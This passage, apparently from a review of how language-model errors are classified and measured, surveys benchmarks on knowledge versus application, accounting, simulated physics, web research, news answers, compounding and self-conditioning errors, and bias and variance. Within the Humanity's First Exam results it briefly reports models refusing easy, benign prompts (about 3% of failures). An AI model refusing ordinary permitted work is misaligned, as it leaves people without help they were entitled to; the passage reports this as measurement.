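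Kim and colleagues then took 702 of the questions and gave two of the models the knowledge needed to answer them. If the labels were right, this should repair knowledge failures and leave most application failures in place. The table shows how many wrong answers became correct for the most common label of each sort:

| Label on the original answer | K-EXAONE | Solar Open |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a fact incorrectly | 91.0% | 84.7% |
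| Stated the right rule but misjudged when it applies | 75.9% | 78.9% |

The labels predicted the direction of the difference, but the difference was small. More than three-quarters of the answers labeled as errors in applying a rule became correct once the model had the relevant knowledge, although the label implied that the model already had it.

Some of the labels may have been wrong. A model can also state a rule correctly but fail to use it, and putting the rule in the prompt might help the model apply it. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt without any help, and Kim and colleagues report no control for this. In the pond example, supplying "area = πr²" could help a model that had misread the question, by drawing attention to the word "area".

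### Separating knowledge from its application

The main part of *KLEAR* is a set of 287 new questions designed to keep the required knowledge fixed while making it harder to apply. GPT-5.5 listed the knowledge behind an existing question and wrote new questions that relied on the same list. In 78 of the new questions, the model being tested must work out whether the case meets the conditions of a single rule. In the other 209, several rules seem to fit and the model must choose between them. People checked the questions that passed the automated tests.

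One question asks which method an investigator used to recover traces of a fire accelerant. The investigator hung activated carbon in the space above some fire debris, then placed the carbon in a solvent. The correct answer is adsorption, because the carbon captured the traces, but the solvent and the space above the debris suggest two other methods.

Kim and colleagues asked each question under three conditions. The Korean model A.X K1 answered this one differently each time:

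1. With no help, it chose the headspace method, which analyses the gas above a sample.
2. With definitions of the methods, it switched to solvent extraction, which was also wrong.
3. With a further explanation of how to choose between the methods, it correctly answered adsorption.

GPT-5.4 had labelled the first answer as an application failure, and in this case the intervention supports the label.

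Taken together, the questions give different results under the two approaches. The next table combines the results of the three Korean models. The reductions are net, because added information also made some correct answers wrong.

| | One rule applies | Several rules compete |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without help | 119 | 395 |
| Labelled as knowledge failures | 25.2% | 19.5% |
| Reduction after supplying knowledge | 73.9% | 48.6% |
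| Further reduction after explaining how to apply it | 11.8% | 21.8% |
| Errors remaining | 14.3% | 29.6% |

Only a fifth of the errors on questions with competing rules were attributed to lack of knowledge in the labels, yet supplying knowledge reduced errors on these questions by almost half. The labels may understate how much missing knowledge contributed, or the added facts may also have made the rules easier to apply.

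The results support a distinction between having knowledge and using it. Once the models had the knowledge, they made far fewer errors on questions with one applicable rule than on questions with competing rules. Explaining how to apply the knowledge then helped all eight models on the questions with competing rules, and the improvement was statistically significant for seven.

GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception, and it had little room to improve. Its accuracy on questions with competing rules rose from 92.3% without help to 94.3% with the knowledge and 97.1% with both kinds of help. Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 89.5% and then to 94.3%.

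The boundary between the two kinds of help is not sharp. For the fire question, the explanation was that the method depends on how the traces are recovered, not where, and that capture on an adsorbent counts as adsorption even if a solvent is used later. This helps the model apply the definitions, but it may also supply a fact missing from the model's stored knowledge. It also nearly gives away the answer, so a correct response afterwards shows only that the model could follow the explanation.

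An intervention still has an advantage over a label because it tests whether a particular remedy works. Developers often want to know this, even if several remedies would fix the same answer and none identifies a unique cause.

### One label, a ranking or several labels

A response can also have more than one thing wrong with it. Suppose the user asks for the pond's area to one decimal place, and the model replies, "The area is 2π × 3 = 19 square metres." It has used the wrong formula and ignored the instruction about rounding. Three labelling schemes would record this differently:

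| Scheme | Used in | Record for this response |
|---|---|---|
| One label | ErrorMap | Wrong formula |
| Ranked labels | *KLEAR* | 1. Wrong formula; 2. Wrong rounding |
| All labels, unranked | ReaLMistake | Parametric knowledge error; instruction-following failure |

ErrorMap's single label per response makes the shares of each error type easy to compare, but it can mislead readers about what would fix a response. Even with the correct formula, the model could reply "28 square metres", which still breaks the rounding instruction.

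Recording every error avoids this problem, but annotators have to find them all, and the resulting list doesn't show which error mattered most. ReaLMistake includes written rules for borderline cases. These rules make such labels more consistent, but they don't show what happened inside the model.

Ranking the errors in a response records them all and shows which is considered the main one. The order is a guess, because nobody observed how much each error contributed. GPT-5.4 gave only one label to 4,941 of the 5,808 responses, and Kim and colleagues used only the first label in their analyses, so each response counts toward only one error type in their published shares.

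Allowing only one label per response, rather than several, can change the results substantially. Of GPT-4's 87 faulty maths responses in ReaLMistake, 92% had an instruction-following failure and 40% had a reasoning error, including 28 responses that had both. If each response could have only one label, the share labelled as reasoning errors could be anywhere from 8% to 40%, depending on how the annotators assigned those 28 responses.

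## Which errors dominate in which tasks

As in the Northgate figures, a kind of error can make up a larger share of a model's failures while becoming rarer. If a model's error rate falls from 40% to 10% while reasoning errors rise from 50% to 80% of its failures, reasoning errors still fall from 20% of responses (40% × 50%) to 8% (10% × 80%).

Researchers who study failures often collect only failed attempts and sort them by cause. This shows what share of the failures each cause accounts for, but not how often it occurs across all attempts. Researchers also write their own lists of causes, so the most common error in one study may not have a category in another.

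### Accounting

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end accounting tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting invoices. Each task concerns one of ten invented companies. The model has to find the relevant files itself, an average of 7.5 per task, and can use spreadsheets, accounting software and code. Accountants wrote the tasks and the criteria for each answer, which an LLM judge applied. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average, but it met all of them in only 9.5% of runs.

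To find out why models failed, accounting experts read low-scoring runs, checked that the errors were real and helped draw up a list of seven broad categories with 39 subclasses. An LLM then gave one label to each of 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models:

| Failure | Claude Fable 5 (24 runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol (28 runs) | Muse Spark 1.1 (22 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 (79%) | 21 (75%) | 13 (59%) |
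| Gathering information | 3 (13%) | 2 (7%) | 5 (23%) |
| Following instructions | 1 (4%) | 4 (14%) | 3 (14%) |
| Planning | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) | 1 (5%) |

The samples are so small that changing the label on one run would move Fable 5's reasoning share by four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 91% for Fable 5 and from 39% to 77% for Muse Spark, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Benchek and colleagues also chose runs with low scores. Most runs missed at least one criterion, and those that missed only one or two might have a different mix of causes. For the same reason, multiplying these shares by an error rate would not show how often each model reasons badly.

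In a typical failure, the model found the right documents and drew the wrong conclusion from them. Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 of restricted funds. In seven runs, a model worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it. None of the 74 runs was labelled as having a faulty calculation, perhaps because the models could run code for arithmetic.

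"Reasoning" is a broad category here. Fable 5's mistake over the donation could also be a misreading of the report, which would make it a context error. The list has no category for false facts recalled from memory, although the prompts leave out methods that a competent accountant would know. A misremembered accounting rule would probably count as a reasoning failure, so the absence of knowledge errors from the table doesn't show that the models knew the rules.

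Giving each run one label also hides some reasoning errors. In one published run, Muse Spark was asked to check how a law firm had recorded costs it paid on behalf of clients. The model found the relevant bills but never opened the document that set out which costs the firm could recover, and it missed $23,500 of fees recorded in the wrong account. It then took a zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting. Benchek and colleagues classify this primarily as a failure to gather information and secondarily as a reasoning error.

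A separate experiment gives some support to the low share of failures attributed to searching and tool use. Benchek and colleagues reran eight of the models in software designed for accounting work, which blocked repeated tool calls and let a model delegate searches to helper agents. Scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points on average, and Fable 5's fell by 0.8. Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, the only improvement too large to attribute to chance. If poor searching had caused most of the failures, better software would probably have helped more.

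### Physics experiments

Accounting tasks require a model to find existing evidence, but the benchmark *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) requires it to produce evidence by running experiments in a simulated world with unfamiliar laws of motion. The model releases particles, observes where they go and can revise its hypotheses over up to 16 rounds. It then submits an explanation of the law and a program that predicts how particles will move.

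Wiemann and colleagues analysed the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in 11 of these worlds. Each model made five attempts per world, or 55 in total. Opus 4.7 failed to predict the motion accurately enough in 30 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 20. Because the number of attempts is known, both the share and the rate can be calculated:

| What went wrong | Opus 4.7: failures | Share | Rate | GPT-5.5: failures | Share | Rate |
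|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right idea, wrong code | 8 | 27% | 15% | 8 | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong conclusion from the data | 10 | 33% | 18% | 5 | 25% | 9% |
| Ignored a contradiction | 8 | 27% | 15% | 2 | 10% | 4% |
| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 10% | 5% | 5 | 25% | 9% |
| Missed a signal in the data | 1 | 3% | 2% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Both models had eight coding failures in 55 attempts. Coding failures make up a larger share of GPT-5.5's failures only because it failed less often for other reasons.

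The other differences are less certain because Opus 4.7 labelled the failures, including its own, by summarising each failed attempt and then choosing a single cause. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and released the summaries and labels so that others can check them. It is hard to predict which model this would favour. One possible bias is that a labeller can see an ignored contradiction only if it appears in the transcript, so a model that writes out more of its reasoning may get this label more often.

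The labels also changed with the list of options. Opus 4.7 classified the same 50 failures a second time by the ability the model lacked. On that list, failing to consider the right kind of law accounted for 15 failures, compared with eight in the table. The second list had different options, such as poor experimental design, which accounted for eight of Opus 4.7's failures and one of GPT-5.5's.

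A few worlds also strongly influence the results. Both models failed every attempt in four worlds, which makes 20 failures for each model and would account for all of GPT-5.5's failures. In a world with a force like the one between electric charges, GPT-5.5 found the correct law in four of five attempts, but its programs broke down when a particle passed straight through the source of the force. With different worlds, GPT-5.5 could easily have had a much smaller share of coding failures.

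Stored facts about real physics are of limited use in these worlds, and the prompt includes a warning that the laws may be different. Wiemann and colleagues use the term "prior knowledge" for cases where a model never considers the right kind of law. This is not a parametric knowledge error as defined here, because the model need not have stated a false fact. In a world with hidden sources of gravity, for example, neither model ever proposed that they existed. Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

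### Research on the web

Deep-research agents are models that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading sources over many steps. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, looked for errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 questions, each model in two software frameworks, for a total of 2,790 runs. They divided each run into spans, which are stretches of work with one immediate goal, such as finding a source or choosing between possible answers. LLMs proposed which spans contained errors, and human experts checked and corrected the proposals.

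Agents made errors in only 2.9% of retrieval spans, compared with 60.5% of the spans in which they compared or chose answers and 51.8% of those in which they wrote up the result. Because agents spend so much of their time searching, retrieval can still account for more errors in total. At these rates, 1,000 retrieval spans would produce 29 errors and 40 decision spans would produce 24, even though each decision span is about 20 times as likely to contain an error.

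Part of this difference comes from how Wang and colleagues define an error. They count every span that relies on an earlier mistake, but not failed searches or tentative guesses. In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from several clues, including when the losing player turned professional. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the clues, then used the date when Zhao Xintong turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser, although Zhao had won. The annotators marked four of the eight spans as errors, including the final answer. ProcessBench's first-error convention would count only the premature choice of match.

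Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors into 18 types of fault, which they grouped into six families. None of the families corresponds exactly to one of the four kinds of error:

| Fault family | Examples | Closest of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint handling | Skipping or relaxing a condition in the question | Instruction-following failure |
| Evidence grounding | Misusing a source, or committing to a claim without support | Usually a context error, but possibly a parametric knowledge error |
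| Entity mapping | Confusing two people, or giving one the other's attributes | Context error or reasoning error |
| Information processing | Extracting the wrong value, or miscalculating | Context error for extraction, reasoning error for calculation |
| Search and retrieval | Writing a poor query, or considering the wrong set of candidates | No clear place |
| Process control | Sticking to an early idea despite later evidence | Reasoning error, if any |

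Evidence problems were the most common, but the label does not show where an unsupported claim came from. An agent may have remembered a false fact, which is a parametric knowledge error, or inferred too much from a web page. Wang and colleagues also found that runs with gaps in evidence were less likely to fail than runs with some rarer faults, such as failing to check one of the question's conditions.

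At least one error appeared in 97.3% of the failed runs, 36.9% of the successful ones and 67.7% of all runs. These figures imply that about half the runs failed, and that about 27% of the runs with an error still reached the right answer. A study that examined only failed runs would miss the errors in those successful runs.

### Questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, measured errors in consumer products. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected responses to 30 questions from real audiences, using the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists evaluated 2,709 responses.

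The table gives the percentage of responses with a significant problem, which the EBU and BBC define as one that could materially mislead the user. They call "Missing background" "context", but it is unrelated to the text supplied in a prompt.

| Problem | All | Gemini | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant problem | 45% | 76% | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 72% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
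| Accuracy | 20% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% |
| Missing background | 14% | about 10% | 23% | about 10% | about 10% |

Gemini was much worse than the others at sourcing, but about equally accurate. If the journalists had reported only what share of each assistant's faulty responses had each type of error, Gemini would have seemed to have less trouble with accuracy. Inaccuracies affected at most 22 ÷ 76 = 29% of its faulty responses, compared with at least 18 ÷ 30 = 60% of Perplexity's.

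Gemini often attributed claims to a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. It made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54% of responses, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU and BBC suggest that this may have happened because Gemini was asked to use a particular broadcaster. If so, people who ask about the news without naming a source would see this problem less often. Copilot gave the shortest answers, which may explain its high rate of missing background.

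The causes of the inaccuracies are harder to establish. After Leo XIV succeeded Pope Francis, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope in some responses. The error could have come from stored knowledge or from an outdated page. Copilot's answer contradicted itself by also giving the date of Francis's death.

The share of responses with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster evaluated only about 120 responses to the shared questions. Languages and available sources differed, and some journalists may have been stricter than others, so these figures are not a reliable ranking of countries.

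In the BBC's own results, responses with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round, based on responses from December 2024, to 37% in 2025. Inaccurate responses fell from 31% to 25% of all responses but rose from 61% to 68% of the faulty ones. The fall in inaccurate responses could be due to chance, but the overall improvement is too large for that. The comparison isn't exact because the earlier round used paid versions of some assistants.

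The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those results come from assistants that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### Separating the tasks from the categories

Reasoning errors dominate the accounting results and sourcing errors dominate the news results, but this does not show that accounting causes more reasoning errors than news does, because the journalists had no category for them. In one case, Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. The EBU and BBC recognise this as a logical error but discuss it under sourcing.

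Here is how the same four mistakes would probably appear in three of the studies:

| Mistake | Four-way division | Accounting | Web research | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a source correctly but infers too much from it | Reasoning error | Reasoning | Evidence grounding | Sourcing or accuracy |
| Overlooks a figure in a document it has opened | Context error | Gathering information | Information processing | Accuracy or missing background |
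| States a false fact from memory | Parametric knowledge error | No category of its own | Evidence grounding | Accuracy |
| Ignores a condition in the request | Instruction-following failure | Following instructions | Constraint handling | No category of its own |

Some differences may come from the tasks themselves. The physics benchmark uses unfamiliar laws, so models have few chances to misremember established facts. When users ask for a particular broadcaster's reporting, an assistant can cite it falsely.

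Comparisons within a study are better evidence, because the models and categories stay the same. 48% of the assistants' responses to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worse on changing stories and disputed judgements than on simple, settled facts. Wang and colleagues likewise found that agents' first errors more often involved processing information they had already collected when the questions came from GAIA than when they came from the study's other two sets. ErrorAtlas extends this approach by applying one list of categories to many datasets.

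## How error rates rise with length and difficulty

Models usually make more errors on complex tasks, but a task can be complex in several ways. Suppose a user supplies a price list and asks a model to total a customer's purchases. Four changes would make this harder:

- More purchases would add more steps.
- Goods sold by weight would make each step more difficult, because the model would have to multiply as well as add.
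- A list of 10,000 prices instead of 100 would lengthen the input without adding any steps.
- Prices in old British money, with 12 pence to a shilling and 20 shillings to a pound, would be rarer in the model's training data.

Rarity mainly affects recall. For example, models had stored facts from little-read Wikipedia articles but often could not retrieve them. The other three factors are easy to confuse because a long task usually has more steps, more text and a greater chance of including a difficult step.

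### The compounding model

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. As with prompts that set several constraints, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is then *p*ⁿ. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set *p*ⁿ = ½ and take logarithms:

*n* = ln(½) / ln(*p*).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to one half | Success over 100 steps |
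|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

When *p* is close to 1, the formula is roughly *n* = 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can handle a task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. For example, a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks small on such a test.

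All three assumptions fail for real models. Some steps are harder than others, one mistake can make the next more likely, and models sometimes correct their mistakes.

### How earlier errors affect later steps

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If "alarm" has the number 88 and "coach" has −31, the total is 88 after the first word and 57 after the second. The model gets the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the user's words, so it only has to look up numbers and add them.

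The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them think before answering. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Under the compounding model, an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would be enough for a 50% chance. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they had to do only one, so the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

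A single mistake makes every later total wrong, so the researchers also checked whether each turn correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the conversation went on.

The growing text or the mistakes in it could cause this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models did worse than on turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the fraction of wrong answers rose. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a correct history but also got worse when it contained errors.

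The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely continuations, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a conversation full of mistakes. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns improved its accuracy. This works for a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but many tasks depend on details from much earlier.

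### Whether thinking protects against earlier errors

When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Telling Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not have this effect.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (July 2026), Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv tested 55 models on tasks with one correct long answer, such as swapping A with T and C with G throughout a DNA sequence. Across all models and tasks, when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. Accuracy fell in this way in both reasoning models and ordinary ones.

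The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Sinha and colleagues | Amit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A running total over many turns | One long answer with many items |
| When the model thinks | Before each turn | Before it starts the final answer |
| Source of the earlier errors | Inserted by the researchers | Made by the model |
| Comparison | Qwen3 models with and without thinking | 15 reasoning models and 40 others |

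A difficult problem can cause a model to make mistakes both early and late, without the early ones causing the late ones. Scoring could also exaggerate the number of late mistakes. Amit and colleagues compared answers with the correct sequence position by position, so a model that left out one letter of DNA near the start would have most of the later letters marked wrong, even if it had swapped each of them correctly.

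In a controlled experiment on the DNA task, they also edited the earlier part of a model's answer and had the model write the next letter again. Introducing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points, while correcting errors raised it by 12. This is good evidence that visible errors cause further errors. But the researchers combined the results for all the models, so the experiment does not show whether thinking makes a difference.

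Sinha and colleagues therefore have the better evidence on thinking, but only for a narrow case. Their thinking models may have avoided the influence of earlier errors without becoming resistant to them, because the software removed old thinking from the conversation and the new thinking did not refer back to earlier answers. A model in the middle of a long final answer does not get a fresh start before each item, so thinking might help in their setting but not in this one.

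Longer answers were separately associated with lower accuracy in the DNA task, but the decline levelled off. Amit and colleagues estimate that accuracy fell by 43 percentage points as the answer grew, with 95% of the fall in the first 67 letters. They did not vary the length experimentally, so length may not have caused the fall.

Thinking increases the number of steps a model can do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that models could total in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under the compounding model, the last three results correspond to one error in about 540, 1,900 and 9,800 steps, so all three models would look nearly perfect on a test of single steps. These models date from 2025, and newer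 ones have overtaken them.

### Errors concentrated on a few hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studies two puzzles in which the number of steps is a poor guide to their difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves *n* discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue counters swap sides along a row, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. When *n* is 12, the Tower of Hanoi takes 4,095 moves and Checkers Jumping takes 168.

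The prompt explained the best strategy. In one version of the test, the model made each move in a separate session and saw only the current position, so it had no history of errors to imitate. Pushkin and Abbé also sampled each move 25 or 50 times to estimate how often the model got it wrong.

In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of 8% or less on every move. In Checkers Jumping with 12 or more counters of each colour, it made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few. When it failed, it had usually chosen the right move but omitted a counter when copying a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 counters of each colour. Different models mostly struggled with different moves.

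An average can hide such steps. If a language model always gets 167 of a puzzle's 168 moves right and has a 40% chance of getting the other one right, it solves the puzzle 40% of the time. Its average accuracy per move is 99.6%, from which the compounding model would predict a success rate of about 55%.

Hard steps also limit how much voting can help. Suppose a model attempts each move three times and takes the majority answer. If it makes independent errors 8% of the time, voting reduces the error rate to about 2%. If it makes the same mistake 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to about 65%, and more votes raise it further. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 counters of each colour but only 16% with 12, although the larger puzzle takes just 25 more moves.

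Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model predict several moves ahead from nearby positions, then choosing moves by a vote among the overlapping predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 counters to 56%. The method works because a step's difficulty partly depends on where the model starts. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the 15-counter puzzle right half the time when it started at that move, but almost always when it started two moves earlier. Correct steps in the model's context can therefore make later steps easier, just as errors can make them harder.

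### Splitting error into bias and variance

Voting helps with mistakes that change from one attempt to the next but not with mistakes that a model repeats. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the two separately:

error = squared bias + variance.

Squared bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. Here, the spread comes from having the same model answer each question at least 30 times, whereas in statistics it usually comes from training a model several times on different data.

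For a question with four options, write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is correct, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose a model chooses A 70% of the time and each of the other options 10% of the time. Its average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so

squared bias = (1 − 0.7)² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12.

Any wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its error is 1² + 1² = 2. The model is wrong 30% of the time, so its average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The variance is 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48, which is 80% of the average error.

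Now suppose another model always answers the same 70% of the questions correctly and always chooses the same wrong option on each of the rest. Its error rate is also 30%, but its variance is zero. Taking the most common answer over many attempts would fix the first model's errors but not the second's.

A model that guesses at random among the four options has a variance share of 50%, because its average answer is far from the correct one. A share of 50% therefore does not mean that half the mistakes are systematic. Hägele and colleagues used a related formula with logarithms for their main multiple-choice results, but found similar patterns with the version shown here.

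In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could be an effect of difficulty, since models reason for longer on harder questions. But among attempts at the same question or task, those with more reasoning or more actions than the median also had a much higher variance share, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Longer reasoning may still not be the cause, since a model that is unsure of an answer might both reason for longer and vary more.

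To study model size, Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. They measured each question's difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions, but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones because bias fell faster than variance, although this trend was noisy.

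When o4-mini's answers to science questions were averaged over several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and the bias did not change, as theory predicts. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error due to variance in every model except Sonnet 4.

A hard science question can take many steps, and a model can go wrong at a different one each time. In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, models repeated the same errors on the hardest moves, possibly because copying a row of counters leaves fewer ways to go wrong.

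### Failures on basic tasks

Even the strongest current models sometimes fail at tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in November, contains 544 prompts for such tasks, including counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variations. Eighteen models attempted each prompt six times without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers.

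The main score is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. This measure is strict, because even if a model gets a prompt right five times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is only one third.

The table compares this score with what the compounding model predicts from a single attempt (*p*¹⁶):

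| Model | One attempt | All 16, predicted | All 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

Models do better than predicted because their failures cluster on particular prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts that a model failed in all six attempts, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

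Every model had at least a 98.5% chance of getting one or more of the 16 answers right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and that most of their errors come from using it inconsistently. But solving one prompt in a group does not prove that a model can solve the other three. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of solving a given prompt rose only from 97.8% with one attempt to 97.9% with four. When it failed a prompt once, it nearly always failed on the other attempts too, which looks more like a gap in ability than inconsistency.

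Kelly and colleagues distinguish four ways to fail. Of 58,752 attempts, 5,823 failed, or 9.9%:

| Way to fail | Share of failures | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 95% | All models, from 2.2% of attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 31.2% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) |
| Refusal | 3% | Only Anthropic's models, at most 1.9% of attempts (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Output limit reached before an answer | 2% | Mostly Anthropic's smaller models, at most 2.0% of attempts (Claude Haiku 5.5) |
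| Fault in the testing software | 0.1% | Five attempts in total |

Only the wrong answers fit the four kinds of error that Kamoi and colleagues define. The other failures are rare, but one is enough to make a set of 16 fail. If these other failures had counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. These mistakes are closest to context errors, if the image counts as part of the context. An LLM judge assigned the causes, and a second judge agreed with it in 84% of cases. The failures on text included 42 reasoning errors in which a model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

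Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking effort from low to high increased its score for all 16 answers from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

Different tasks were also difficult for people and for models. People were least accurate on the mathematical tasks (76%) and most accurate on the visual ones (84%), while the models averaged 98% on the mathematical tasks and 83% on the visual ones. The human figures cover all the original prompts, but the model figures cover only those left after the researchers removed prompts that people often got wrong. A task that people find easy may therefore be one of the harder ones for a model.

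None of these rates describes everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after prompt collection ended, so the selection did not target them directly, but it still favoured tasks on which models tend to fail.

### How wrong reference answers inflate error rates

On easy tests, some recorded failures are correct responses to faulty questions. Suppose a fraction *m* of the reference answers are wrong, the model's true error rate is *e*, and the model never happens to match a wrong reference answer. Then

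measured error rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *e*.

With 2% of the reference answers wrong, this gives:

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of recorded failures that are correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.2% | 3% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |

Wrong labels on 2% of a benchmark's questions hardly affect a weak model's score but can triple the measured error rate of a very strong one. A perfect model would still appear to fail 2% of the time, and because it would fail the same questions at every attempt, its errors would look like bias. Hägele and colleagues assume that their benchmarks contain no wrong labels, so any that do exist would make models' errors look more consistent than they are.

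Checks of benchmarks have found faulty items. The experts who examined GPT-4o's failures on MMLU-Pro attributed 2% of them to faults in the test. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of prompts whose originals most people could solve, but discarded 115 of them (46%) after a further audit. Their reasons included ambiguous wording or images, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variations that changed the task. They do not say how many groups had wrong reference answers, so the 46% is not a mislabelling rate.

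An earlier check had found far fewer problems. A reviewer looked at 248 incorrect human answers to the original prompts and blamed the prompt or reference answer for only four. The audit also covered the variations and the grading, but the difference still suggests that looking only at people's mistakes misses many faulty items.

Some faults may remain in the final benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra consistently failed 11 of the 544 prompts, or about 2%. There is no evidence that 11 reference answers are wrong, though that many errors in different groups would explain almost all of its shortfall. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the recorded wrong answers and judged that about 3% of them, roughly 170 across the 18 models, might be correct. If these were spread evenly, they would include about nine of GPT-6.2 Astra's 73 wrong answers, and most of its recorded errors would still be real.

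Rechecking only the recorded failures also biases the results, because it can turn a failure into a success but cannot find a wrong response that passed by matching a wrong reference answer.

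## Detecting and correcting errors automatically

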